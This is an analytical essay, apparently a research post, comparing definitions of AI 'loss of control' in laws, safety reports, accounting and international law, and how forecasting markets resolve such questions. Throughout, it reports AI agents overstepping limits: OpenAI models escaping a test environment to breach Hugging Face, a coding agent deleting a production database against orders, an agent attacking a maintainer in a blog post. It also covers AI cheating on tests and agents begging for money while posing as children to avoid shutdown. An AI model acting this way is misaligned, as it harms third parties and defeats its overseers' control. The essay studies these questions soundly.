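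At $10 a day per copy, the agent in the growth example would have cost about $53,000 by the time it passed 500 copies. Cheaper hosting would lower that figure, but somebody would still have to pay it, and an agent that earns a dollar a month cannot. Some agents ask for money instead. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes many messages in which agents beg for $20 and warn that they will otherwise be shut down. Some of these agents pretend to be children.

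An agent's running costs are less likely to stop it when the operator has forgotten that she is paying them. An agent on a company credit card can run for years if nobody checks the statement. A dormant agent costs almost nothing, so an unpaid bill may never end it. Cutting off the money can also be slow. An agent with $600 in its account and costs of $15 a day would run for another 40 days after its backer stopped paying. A backer with no other way to stop it would therefore fail a capacity test with a seven-day limit.

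## Which test laws, standards and safety reports use

Most of the main AI laws and official reports describe control as an ability, so under them an agent that somebody could stop is not out of control. None of them sets a limit on how many days stopping it may take. A backer who has to wait 40 days for an agent's money to run out would fail a capacity test with a seven-day limit, but these documents contain no such limit. A few contain phrases about missing supervision, which can apply to an agent as soon as its operator stops watching it.

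### The European code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice shows companies how to comply with the European Union's AI Act. It lists loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess. As Barrett and colleagues quote the code, this risk comes from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

An operator who ignores a working agent still has all three abilities, so the agent is under control. The definition lists ways the risk may arise, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to goal changes, but does not include neglect.

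The word "or" complicates this, because if losing any one of the abilities is enough, people can lose control of something they can still switch off. TEE_HEE's makers could cut its power but could not alter the sealed program. However, the code is about models, and TEE_HEE's model ran outside the sealed area, where the company hosting it could presumably replace it. The code is also not aimed at people like TEE_HEE's makers, since its safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

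Stix and colleagues argue that the other word, "reliably", means loss of control may already be happening. They mention AI systems that cheat to get a high score on a test, and a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being told not to change anything. People could shut these systems down but could not count on them to follow directions. An agent that somebody can stop may therefore count as out of control because it disobeys, but not because nobody is giving it orders.

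### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it acts in unwanted ways. In a loss-of-control scenario, one or more systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". MJ Rathbun never met this definition, because its operator could apparently have turned off the machine. The word "anyone" also excludes cases where the operator has lost control but a host or a government still has it.

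The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) keeps "outside of anyone's control" but now requires regaining control to be "either extremely costly or impossible". Suppose an agent has spread through a power company's computers, and engineers know that they can remove it by shutting down the grid for a month. They have a clear path to regaining control, but it is ruinous. Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the 2025 wording left such cases open. The 2026 wording includes them by adding something like the cost limit *c* from the capacity test, though without a figure.

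*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new definition because it is narrow enough to pick out catastrophic cases. The paper then classifies incidents by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It adds that people could lose control for good without dying out, for instance by ending up on the margins.

The 2025 edition also distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, such as hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss, people either delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or stop overseeing the systems because they trust them and are not required to check.

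The 2025 edition presents passive loss as one kind of loss-of-control scenario, and its definition of such a scenario requires that there be no clear path back. So although the version based on trust sounds like abdication, passive loss is better read as describing how people get into that position. A benefits office that let an AI system decide claims for ten years, until nobody on the staff could do the work, might be in it. The traveller who slept while an agent watched air fares was not, since she could have got up and stopped the agent. She would still count as having passively lost control under Barrett and colleagues' summary, which describes passive loss as people no longer exercising meaningful oversight.

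The 2026 edition is harder to apply to a single neglected agent. Its chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind. A footnote describes passive loss of control as the broad adoption of AI undermining human control because people rely on it too much for decisions or other important functions of society. That description does not cover one hobbyist who stops reading an agent's blog.

Both editions say that people might give up control on purpose. The 2025 edition suggests that one motivated person could tell a capable enough system to resist interference and ignore later requests. That person might want to cause harm, protect the system from outsiders, or see superior machines replace humanity. The 2026 edition adds that people who become emotionally attached to AI systems may want to free them from restrictions. According to the 2025 edition, researchers have done little work on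 safeguards against deliberate loss of control.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* goes further by naming the deliberate release of highly agentic systems as a way loss of control could occur. Its examples are Conway, a project for agents that pay for their own computing, and Moltbook, a social network for agents. It cites both as evidence that agents can already earn money to keep themselves running. The agents in *OpenLife*, however, could not cover their costs. The 2026 Consensus keeps the 2025 requirement that there be no clear path to regaining control, so releasing an agent is not in itself a loss of control if somebody can still stop it.

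### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the developers of the most powerful models. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which legislators introduced in January 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

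The amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
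- It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

California's law contains the same definition, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes.

The wording about oversight is an exercise test. Suppose an agent steals $2 billion from a bank overnight while the engineer who could have stopped it is asleep. The theft qualifies because nobody was supervising the agent, even though a phone call to the engineer would have ended it. The wording about evasion would not cover this theft, because the agent did not evade anyone. Neither wording covers MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh, because a hostile blog post is not one of the listed crimes and this one did far less than $1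 billion in damage.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Both states include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", but neither law defines loss of control. Suppose a hospital lets an agent adjust drug doses overnight, and it injures a patient before a nurse switches it off in the morning. The model's developer must report this under the exercise test once it learns of the injury, but may not have to under the capacity test.

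The legislators seem more likely to have meant the capacity test. To describe unsupervised conduct, they wrote "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and courts usually presume that different words in a statute mean different things. But no court seems to have decided this question.

An earlier version of the RAISE Act, which legislators passed in June 2025, came closer to covering unsteered agents. It listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if the behavior showed an increased risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. The amendment replaced the whole article, and none of the new definitions depends on whether a user asked for what the model did. The nearest one covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, which is active loss of control.

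The old wording would have been hard to apply to agents. ChaosGPT's programmer asked it to destroy humanity, so its search for nuclear weapons was at a user's request. MJ Rathbun's operator asked for bug fixes and a blog, and it is debatable whether that request covered an attack the agent published there.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate on 29 September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely various incidents are, including loss of control. Under the bill's definition, which Stix and colleagues quote in full, an AI system is in a loss-of-control scenario if, for example, it breaks rules set by its designers or operators, pursues goals they did not intend, operates "beyond the scope intended", or subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms.

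Apart from the item about oversight and shutdown, this tests whether the system does what people meant it to do, so it is neither an exercise test nor a capacity test. An unsteered agent that only fixes bugs, as intended, would count as under control. MJ Rathbun probably would not, since its operator apparently did not intend it to attack anyone. An agent that nobody could stop would count as under control as long as it behaved as intended.

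The definition also gives odd results when designers and operators want different things. Read literally, it implies that control was lost when ChaosGPT's second agent refused to research weapons, because that agent disobeyed its operator's program. If the agent had agreed to help, that might also have been a loss of control, because OpenAI had not intended its model to plan the end of humanity.

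The list ends with a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". The definition covers only grave cases if "so as to be harmful to humanity" applies to every item. If it applies only to the last, minor failures also count as loss of control, such as a chatbot answering in English after its user asks for French.

### Research definitions

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has one of the plainest capacity tests. IST's *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control as a model departing so far from its authorised constraints that an operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes". Stix and colleagues quote a definition from the research organisation RAND that applies when human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Oversight can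 fail because it does not work or because nobody is doing it, so RAND's definition could cover an unsteered agent that caused a disaster.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research treat loss of control as a matter of degree. They measure persistence by both how hard it is to keep the AI system from doing further harm and how hard it is to interrupt harm it has already started. If an agent releases a computer virus, switching off the agent keeps it from doing anything more but does not stop the virus. An unsteered agent that somebody can easily stop is at most a "deviation", the mildest of their three grades, and only if it causes some harm or inconvenience. Their scale does not cover an agent that nobody is watching but that does no harm.

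Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, proposed a different classification in 2020. He distinguished four kinds of control by how an AI system treats people's wishes, and illustrated them with a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car stops in the middle of the motorway as soon as its passenger tells it to stop. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and pulls over where it is safe. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has decided that exercise would do them good.

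An AI with delegated control resembles an unsteered agent, which acts on its own idea of what its operator would want. Whether delegated control counts as control is disputable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) takes Yampolskiy to mean that handing all decisions to AI would lead to loss of control. But his four kinds of control do not specify whether anybody could intervene. If the car taking the passenger to the gym has a working emergency brake, the passenger still passes the capacity test.

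Uuk and colleagues exclude delegated control and passive loss from their study. They define loss of control as a situation where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior, but they study only systems that seek power and resist correction without anyone intending it. They chose these because the consequences would be the most severe and the hardest to reverse. They reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in models released up to mid-2025, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They used this term to mean that there is some evidence for it, with serious limitations, not that it is unlikely.

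The choice makes sense for a review of laboratory tests, because those tests measure what models do, not whether their operators are paying attention. But it means the verdict does not apply to abandoned agents, so it is not evidence that releasing an agent and walking away is fairly safe, or that it is dangerous.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, give a good reason to study the passive kind as well. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security and open-source intelligence, and concluded that human oversight degrades as agents prove useful. Operators check outputs less critically, lose track of what an agent has done, and end up giving it authority they never meant to. This can happen without the agent gaining any new abilities. In one of their examples, from December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine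 bug to fix but deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They argue that detecting this kind of loss means watching how people respond to an agent rather than what the agent does.

Here is how these definitions treat an agent that nobody is steering but that its operator could easily stop:

| Definition | Operative words | Closest test | Does the agent qualify as out of control? |
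|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | "ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down" | Capacity | No, unless it ignores directions |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | "no clear path to regaining control" | Capacity | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | "extremely costly or impossible" | Capacity, with a cost limit | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE, catastrophic risk | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Exercise | Yes, if it commits a listed crime on a huge scale |
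| SB 53 and RAISE, incident reports | "loss of control", undefined | Unclear | Probably not |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "beyond the scope intended", among others | Mostly neither | Only if it departs from what people intended |
| IST | "can no longer prevent or constrain" | Capacity | No |
| Stix and colleagues | Severity and persistence | Capacity, by degree | At most a "deviation" |
| Uuk and colleagues | No longer able to "predict or steer" | Capacity | No, unless it is also unpredictable |

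### Accounting and company law

Accountants face the same choice when they decide whether one company controls another. A company that controls another business has to include that business's assets and debts in its own accounts. Under IFRS 10, the international standard in force since 2013, control requires power over the business, returns that depend on how well it does, and the ability to use the power to affect those returns. Power means having rights that give "the current ability to direct" the activities that most affect the business's returns. A company with those rights has power even if it has never used them.

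This is a capacity test because accounts are supposed to show investors what a group of companies commands and owes. If only exercised control counted, a company could move its debts into a separate business, leave that business alone, and report that it did not control it. An earlier rule, SIC-12, dealt specifically with businesses that ran on "autopilot" because their founders had fixed the important decisions in advance. Founders could not escape the rule by giving all their instructions at the start.

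IFRS 10 also allows some delay in exercising control. The time allowed depends on when decisions can be made, so the standard does not need a fixed number of days. In one of its examples, a majority shareholder must give 30 days' notice of a meeting to change the company's policies. It still has the current ability to direct the company, because nobody else could change those policies sooner. An investor whose contract to buy a majority will not complete for six months does not have that ability yet.

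The standard is also stricter than the capacity test because being able to stop something is not enough. A lender that can seize a borrower's assets after a default has only a "protective" right, which does not give it power over the borrower. By analogy, TEE_HEE's makers would not have had power over it in its first week, when they could cut the electricity but not direct what it did. GitHub would not have had power over MJ Rathbun either, although it could have suspended the account.

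Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, tests whether a shareholder is in control differently depending on its share of the votes. A controlling shareholder owes duties to the others, and courts may examine its dealings with the company closely. A shareholder with more than half the votes counts as controlling even if it never uses that power. For a shareholder with less than half, courts traditionally required proof that it actually controlled the company's affairs.

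In the leading case, *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), Alcatel owned 43.3% of Lynch Communication Systems, and an Alcatel representative had told Lynch's directors, "You have to do what we tell you." The directors gave way, and the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that Alcatel controlled the company.

An exercise test suits minority shareholders because the other shareholders could outvote them, so the size of their stake does not show that they are in charge. If a large stake were enough by itself to count as control, investors might avoid buying one for fear of owing duties to the other shareholders.

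Delaware amended its corporate law in March 2025. A minority shareholder without the right to choose most of the board now counts as controlling only if it has at least a third of the votes and "power to exercise managerial authority", which together must amount to the power of a majority owner. As worded, the law requires the shareholder to have power but not to use it, which moves it towards a capacity test. It also makes control harder to establish, because a shareholder with a quarter of the votes who dictated every decision in practice could count as controlling under the old cases but would not now. The fixed minimum excludes some shareholders who control the company in practice, but it helps investors know in advance whether they will count as controlling.

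### States and military commanders

In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but held that this did not make it responsible for their abuses. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The court also found no clear evidence that the United States had actually exercised enough control to treat the contras as acting on its behalf.

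The court also considered the "potential control" that came from being able to cut off aid. It noted that authorisation for American military aid had ended in October 1984 and that the contras had apparently kept fighting. An operator who stops paying for an agent may similarly find that it keeps running.

Nicaragua wanted the court to treat the contras' acts as American acts. An exercise test suits that purpose because a government that could have prevented a killing has not necessarily carried it out. The court still held the United States responsible for its own acts, including laying mines in Nicaragua's waters and arming the contras.

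The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered a different kind of responsibility in the *Čelebići* case, named after a prison camp in Bosnia where guards murdered and tortured detainees in 1992. The judges had to decide when a superior is guilty of failing to deal with subordinates' crimes. They held in 1998, and again on appeal in 2001, that the superior must have had the "material ability" to prevent or punish the crimes. The appeal judges added that even substantial influence was not enough. The tribunal convicted Zdravko Mucić, the camp's commander, but acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated military forces in the area, because Delalić did not have that ability over the guards.

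An exercise test would have defeated the purpose here, because a commander who gave no orders would have had no control and so no responsibility. The most negligent commanders would have been the safest from prosecution. But the capacity to intervene was not enough to make a superior guilty. The superior also had to have known, or had reason to know, about the crimes and to have failed to take reasonable measures.

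Both courts used the phrase "effective control", but in *Nicaragua* it meant directing particular operations, while in *Čelebići* it meant being able to prevent or punish crimes.

Neither ruling applies to AI agents, but the same reasoning gives sensible results for MJ Rathbun. If its operator's statement is true, the attack was not the operator's own act, as it would have been if the operator had ordered it. But the operator failed to intervene by leaving the agent running after the backlash began, whoever wrote the post.

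The purposes of the AI definitions probably explain their tests too. Safety reports are mostly about whether anyone could still halt a disaster, so they describe control as an ability. The California and New York wording on unsupervised conduct seems closer in purpose to the test in *Nicaragua*, because it separates crimes a model commits by itself from crimes a person commits with a model's help. For that purpose, it matters whether someone was supervising the model at the time, and an unused off switch makes no difference.

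## How forecasting questions resolve under each test

A court can interpret "control" in light of a law's purpose, but the resolver of a forecasting question usually has only a few paragraphs of criteria, written by someone who may never have thought about an agent that nobody steers. Three questions on Manifold and one from a Stanford workshop show how much the resolution depends on the wording. Manifold is a prediction market where users trade with play money, and whoever writes a question normally resolves it.

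### Damage of $100 million

Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* resolves YES if an AI system "loses control" in 2026 and directly causes more than $100 million in damage. Traders put the chance at 25% in May 2026. Under the criteria, which an AI wrote, a system has lost control if it operates in ways its developers did not intend, evades human oversight, or "behaves autonomously in harmful ways". The question resolves NO if the system was operating as designed, even if it did harm, or if people caused the damage by misusing it.

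Suppose a metals company has an agent that buys copper without approval. It misreads a price and orders so much that the company loses $150 million. The purchasing manager could have stopped it from her phone, but she was asleep. The agent acted autonomously and caused harm, which suggests YES. But the company designed it to buy copper without approval, so a resolver could also decide that it was operating as designed and answer NO. The manager's ability to stop the agent does not affect the answer, because it is not part of the criteria.

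The word "developers" is also ambiguous. For ChaosGPT, it could mean OpenAI, the author of Auto-GPT, or the anonymous programmer, and only the programmer intended ChaosGPT to try to destroy humanity. If ChaosGPT had done $100 million in damage, a resolver would probably have called that human misuse and answered NO.

MJ Rathbun comes closer to meeting the definition because its operator apparently did not intend the attack on Scott Shambaugh. Under the question's rules, the resolver consults the AI Incident Database, which lists the attack and includes The Shamblog's post among its reports. The question would still resolve NO on that incident because the damage was far less than $100 million.

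A similar Manifold question, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, accepts 100 deaths in place of the money. A trader asked about a case of neglect, in which people had not checked on an AI although their contract required regular checks, and the question's author called it "a clear YES". The author also ruled that a disaster counts if a person tells an AI to cause one and leaves the planning to the AI. A successful ChaosGPT would therefore count under this question, though probably not under the $100 million one.

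### A public "rogue AI" incident

Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* resolves YES if a major AI "not trained to cause harm" causes or attempts significant harm and the public finds out. "Major" means close to the best available at the time. The market stood at 89% in July 2025.

The criteria do not mention control. One of the author's examples is an assistant that installs a hidden program to restart it if anyone turns it off. The assistant would count even if its owner was watching and removed the program within a minute. An agent that nobody has looked at for a year does not count if it has done no harm.

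The question excludes two cases. One is ChatGPT occasionally giving advice that would be harmful if someone followed it. The other is a graduate student deliberately training an AI to break out of toy test environments, which then breaks out of a real one. The question is about "spontaneously developing harmful goals", so it matters where the goal came from.

ChaosGPT's programmer typed in its goals rather than training the model on them. The criteria, read literally, might still cover ChaosGPT, since nobody had trained GPT-4 to do harm and the author interprets "attempts" liberally. The author had also named GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as major AIs on 2 April 2023, three days before ChaosGPT's first video. But the question was still open more than two years later, so the author presumably did not count ChaosGPT. MJ Rathbun is a better candidate, because nobody is known to have told it to attack anyone.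 A resolver would have to decide whether a hostile blog post is harmful enough to count alongside another of the author's examples, a chatbot that blackmails its users.

*Markets by Vincent Luczkow* lists a narrower question, whether an AI will escape containment by 2029, which stood at 58% in June 2026. An agent that someone deliberately put on the internet has not escaped by being there, so abdication alone could not resolve this question YES.

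### A million deaths

The Manifold market *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* is about when rogue AI will have killed at least a million people. In February 2026 it had only eight traders, and its prices implied a 3% chance of this happening before 2030 and a 22% chance of it not happening before 2100. The AI's actions must be "not reasonably predictable by its operators", and incidents do not count if the operators knew of the risks but ignored them.

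This could exclude many cases of abdication. Suppose someone read Auto-GPT's warning about unauthorised actions in continuous mode, left the agent running and went on holiday, and the agent caused a million deaths. A resolver could reasonably decide that the operator had ignored a known risk. The operator's knowledge would then exclude the deaths from the count, whereas in *Čelebići* knowledge of crimes helped to make a commander guilty. Publicising the dangers of unattended agents more widely would therefore reduce the number of disasters the question can cover.

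A resolver could avoid this by requiring the operator to have known about the particular risk, such as that the agent might contaminate a water supply, and not just that it might do something unauthorised. This narrower reading seems better, because almost everyone who runs an agent has heard that AI can be dangerous, so the broad reading would leave hardly anything to forecast. But under either reading the resolver has to find out what the operator knew, and the operator may be anonymous.

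### A billion dollars without deliberate guidance

In April 2025, Potts's *Propel AI hands-on session* asked small groups at Stanford to score from 0 to 100 the claim that, before 2030, an autonomous AI would cause more than $1 billion in harm through actions that were not "the result of deliberate guidance by humans". This is close to an exercise test, since the answer depends on what people did rather than what they could have done.

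How this test treats an unsteered agent depends on whether launch instructions count as guidance. The metals company deliberately told its agent to buy copper but did not tell it to misread a price. The loss resulted from guidance if guidance covers everything an agent does in carrying out its task, but not if it covers only the particular actions the agent was told to take. The narrower reading makes more sense, for the same reason that launch instructions do not count as steering for a whole run.

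The groups could also rewrite the claim before scoring it, and the slides do not name a resolver. Two groups that both wrote "40" may therefore have been forecasting different things.

Another question, Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, does not test for guidance or control. A company's own people must have started the agent without meaning to damage the company, but how closely the agent followed instructions does not matter. At a large enough company, the copper purchase would count if the loss passed $1 billion, whether or not the manager could have stopped it. Damage from faulty code written by an agent does not count if a person approved the code, even without reading it.

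### Six agents under five tests

These questions differ in too many ways to show the effect of the test of control by itself. The invented question from March 2023 does show it, since that question asked only whether an AI agent would act on the public internet while outside human control and did not require any damage.

The best recent contrast to the released agents is a case in which the operator was trying to contain its agents. In July 2026, OpenAI models left an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats this as evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI investigated and began stopping the test runs. It connected the runs to the break-in the next day.

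In the table, YES means the agent was out of control and the invented question, with its deadline moved to fit, resolves YES. Steering or stopping the agent has to work within seven days of a decision to do so, at little cost. In the last column, an agent is out of control only if its operator involuntarily lost the ability to steer, stop or contain it.

| Agent and moment | Exercise test | Operator can steer | Operator can stop | Anyone can stop | Loss must be involuntary |
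|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT, first run | YES | NO | NO | NO | NO |
| Truth Terminal, October 2024 | NO | NO | NO | NO | NO |
| MJ Rathbun, during the attack | YES | NO | NO | NO | NO |
| TEE_HEE, day two | YES | YES | NO | NO | NO |
| Invented self-copying agent, day 45 | YES | YES | YES | NO, if a host helps | YES |
| OpenAI's models, 12 July 2026 | YES | Unclear | NO | NO | YES |

ChaosGPT and MJ Rathbun are both cases of abdication, so a question about either one resolves YES only under the exercise test. ChaosGPT's programmer could have steered it, though clumsily, by stopping the program, typing in new goals and restarting it. MJ Rathbun's operator could have sent the agent a message at any time. The Shamblog points out that the operator later posted a statement on the agent's own blog, so they still had access to it.

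Truth Terminal resolves NO under every test because Andy Ayrey chose what it posted. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes people copying Truth Terminal's text and posting it to X by hand, but CIP describes the agent as having limited autonomy to post. If some posts went out before Ayrey had read them, those posts resolve YES under the exercise test.

TEE_HEE's makers could cut its power but not change the sealed program, so they pass both stopping tests and fail the steering test. The last column is also NO, because they gave up steering on purpose. So someone could accept that the makers could not direct the agent and still deny that it was out of control.

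By day 45 the invented agent has about 364 copies. Its operator can delete 50 a day, so she would need 14 days, twice the seven-day limit, and the answer on stopping is YES. A resolver who allowed her two weeks would answer NO. The answer on steering is the same as on stopping if correcting a copy takes her as long as deleting it and a corrected copy stops multiplying. To finish within seven days, she would need to remove 75 copies a day. In the "anyone can stop" column, the agent is under control if a hosting company can remove the other 25 a day, and out of control if nobody can help. The answer in the last column is YES because she never decided to give up her ability to stop the agent in time. A stricter resolver might count ignoring it for six weeks as a choice and answer NO.

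Under the exercise test, the question resolves YES for OpenAI's models because nobody was correcting them while they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he was "not really sure" why a leading lab would not monitor its agents' logs constantly (Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*). It is unclear whether OpenAI could have steered the models, because nobody tried to redirect them during the break-in and they were already doing something the company had not intended.

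OpenAI could probably have stopped the models, though, because they were running in its own tests, which it began shutting down on the day of the alert. A week earlier it did not know there was anything to stop, but the capacity test doesn't consider whether anyone notices. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), but could not end OpenAI's test, so the NO under "anyone can stop" depends on OpenAI's ability to stop the models.

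The last column is YES because OpenAI meant to contain the models and failed. So on this reading, an agent can be out of control even if its operator could have switched it off at any time. A resolver who considered only whether the agent could be stopped would answer NO.

### The July 2026 incident under the real questions

Commentators disagreed about whether the models had gone rogue, and a question's resolver and a trader who lost money might disagree in the same way. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behavior far outside what OpenAI intended. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word because it makes software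 sound human. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told, but still calls it a misaligned AI going rogue.

On Woodward's view, the $100 million question would resolve NO for this incident, because the models were operating as designed. On Hobbhahn's view, the incident would meet the definition of loss of control. The disagreement does not affect the outcome here, because the damage seems to have been less than $100 million. Forlini reports that OpenAI's investigation used 3 million hours of chip time, which experts valued at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI may have moved that computing power from other research, in which case even this was not extra spending.

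The "rogue AI" question has no such threshold, and it probably resolves YES because of the incident. The incident resembles one of the author's examples, a chatbot that in effect hacks its way out of the box. It also partly resembles the graduate student's project, since OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had relaxed some safeguards. But OpenAI says it did not set out to teach the models to leave the test or attack another company.

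If the models had killed a million people, the exclusion for known risks would have been hard to apply. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp what it meant. A resolver would have to decide whether one team's knowledge counts as the company's.

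Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that it was no surprise the models could carry out such an attack, but treats their choice to do so as a separate matter. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports an argument that does not make this distinction. It holds that the outcome should not have been very surprising, because people at OpenAI had turned off some safeguards. On that view, the operator could have predicted the outcome, and the deaths would not have counted.

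The incident meets the second half of Potts's claim, since nobody guided the models to attack Hugging Face, but it cost far less than $1 billion.

### A forecast that mixes two readings

A forecaster who does not know which test the resolver will apply has to allow for both. Suppose a version of the invented question closes at the end of this year and does not define control. Under the exercise test, an agent is almost certain to act on the internet while nobody steers it, so the forecaster gives that a probability of 0.98. Under the capacity test she gives it 0.04. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the resolver will apply the exercise test. Her forecast should then be

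> 0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.04 = 0.294 + 0.028 = 0.322

Her Brier score will be (1 − 0.322)² = 0.460 if the question resolves YES, and 0.322² = 0.104 if it resolves NO. Given her own probabilities, she should expect a score of about 0.218. If the resolver had announced the test in advance, she would have forecast either 0.98 or 0.04 and expected a score of about 0.033. So about 85% of her expected error comes from not knowing what the resolver means by "control".

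She would learn little about AI from the outcome, because it would mostly reflect which test the resolver used. If the question resolves YES, the probability that the resolver used the exercise test is 0.294/0.322, or 91%. If it resolves NO, the probability that the resolver used the capacity test is 99%.

Changes in the forecast are just as hard to interpret. If she sees alarming new research and doubles the probability under the capacity test from 0.04 to 0.08, her forecast rises to 0.350. It would rise to the same figure if she learned nothing about AI but raised the chance that the resolver applies the exercise test from 30% to 33%, perhaps after reading one of the resolver's old comments. Anyone watching the price rise from 32 to 35 cents could not tell which had happened.

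Two traders with identical views on AI could also bet heavily against each other. If one sees a 10% chance that the resolver will use the exercise test and the other sees an 80% chance, their forecasts are 13.4% and 79.2%. The winner will be the trader who better predicted how the resolver would interpret the question's wording.

Traders have noticed this problem. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* required incidents to be directly attributable to a problem with an AI system or its misuse, and set an even stricter standard for misaligned agents. One trader predicted that nothing would ever meet the standard, and that this "will say more about the resolver than the question". The author replied that the standard was deliberately strict, to avoid resolving YES on rumours.

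Cancelling a disputed question spares forecasters a bad score but also reverses the trades of people who were right. When the creator of the Manifold question about $1 billion in losses planned to cancel any year that had only borderline incidents, a trader objected that this would take back profits people had already made. The creator then agreed to choose YES or NO where possible.

### Whether harm thresholds settle the dispute

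One reasonable defence of leaving "control" vague is that questions worth asking usually require serious harm. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, which compares forecasts from Manifold and Metaculus, starts with disasters that cause $1 billion in damage or 100 deaths. An air-fare agent that works unattended overnight will not cause that much harm. An agent that does may well be one that nobody could stop, in which case both tests give the same answer. A trader on Manifold's $100 million question found it hard to imagine an incident that large without an AI autonomous enough "to root itself permanently in some unsecured servers".

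This works when harm builds up slowly and visibly. If a faulty agent costs a company $1 million a day and somebody notices and switches it off on the third day, the damage is $3 million. The damage would take 100 days to reach $100 million, and if the company had been trying to stop the agent for most of that time, the agent would also be out of control under the capacity test.

The two tests would give different answers about an agent that does its damage overnight, before anyone looks, even if the off switch works perfectly the next morning. Over an eight-hour night, an agent would reach $100 million in damage at $12.5 million an hour, and $1 billion at $125 million an hour. An agent that writes blog posts is unlikely to do either, but one that trades commodities or makes payments for a large bank might.

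Agents that influence markets are another exception. If a coin like Truth Terminal's GOAT had a billion units in circulation and its price fell from 50 cents to 30 after the agent posted something foolish, holders would lose $200 million on paper. The $100 million question counts "economic harm from market disruptions", so the resolver would have to decide whether the agent was out of control even though its maker could have shut it down at any time. The question about $1 billion in losses generally excludes market swings.

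Even where the dispute remains, a threshold reduces its effect on forecasters' scores. Suppose there is a 6% chance that an unsteered agent will do $100 million of damage this year, and a 1% chance that an agent nobody can stop will do so. If the chance that the exercise test applies is still 30%, the right forecast is 0.30 × 0.06 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.025. Not knowing the test now accounts for only about 2% of the expected Brier score, compared with 85% before, so the defence succeeds by that measure.

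The forecast could mislead people who use it. A government deciding how much to spend on ways to stop runaway agents would see 2.5%, even though the forecaster thinks the chance of damage from an unstoppable one is 1%. A low damage threshold would not protect the forecasters either. The 2025 Manifold question counted an incident as serious at $100,000, which an agent could reach by deleting the wrong database while its operator was briefly away.

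A threshold can also shift the argument from whether an agent was out of control to how to measure the damage. OpenAI delayed some of its training after the July incident. If a resolver counted the lost time as damage, someone would have to estimate its cost, and the total might be much larger than the cost of the investigation.

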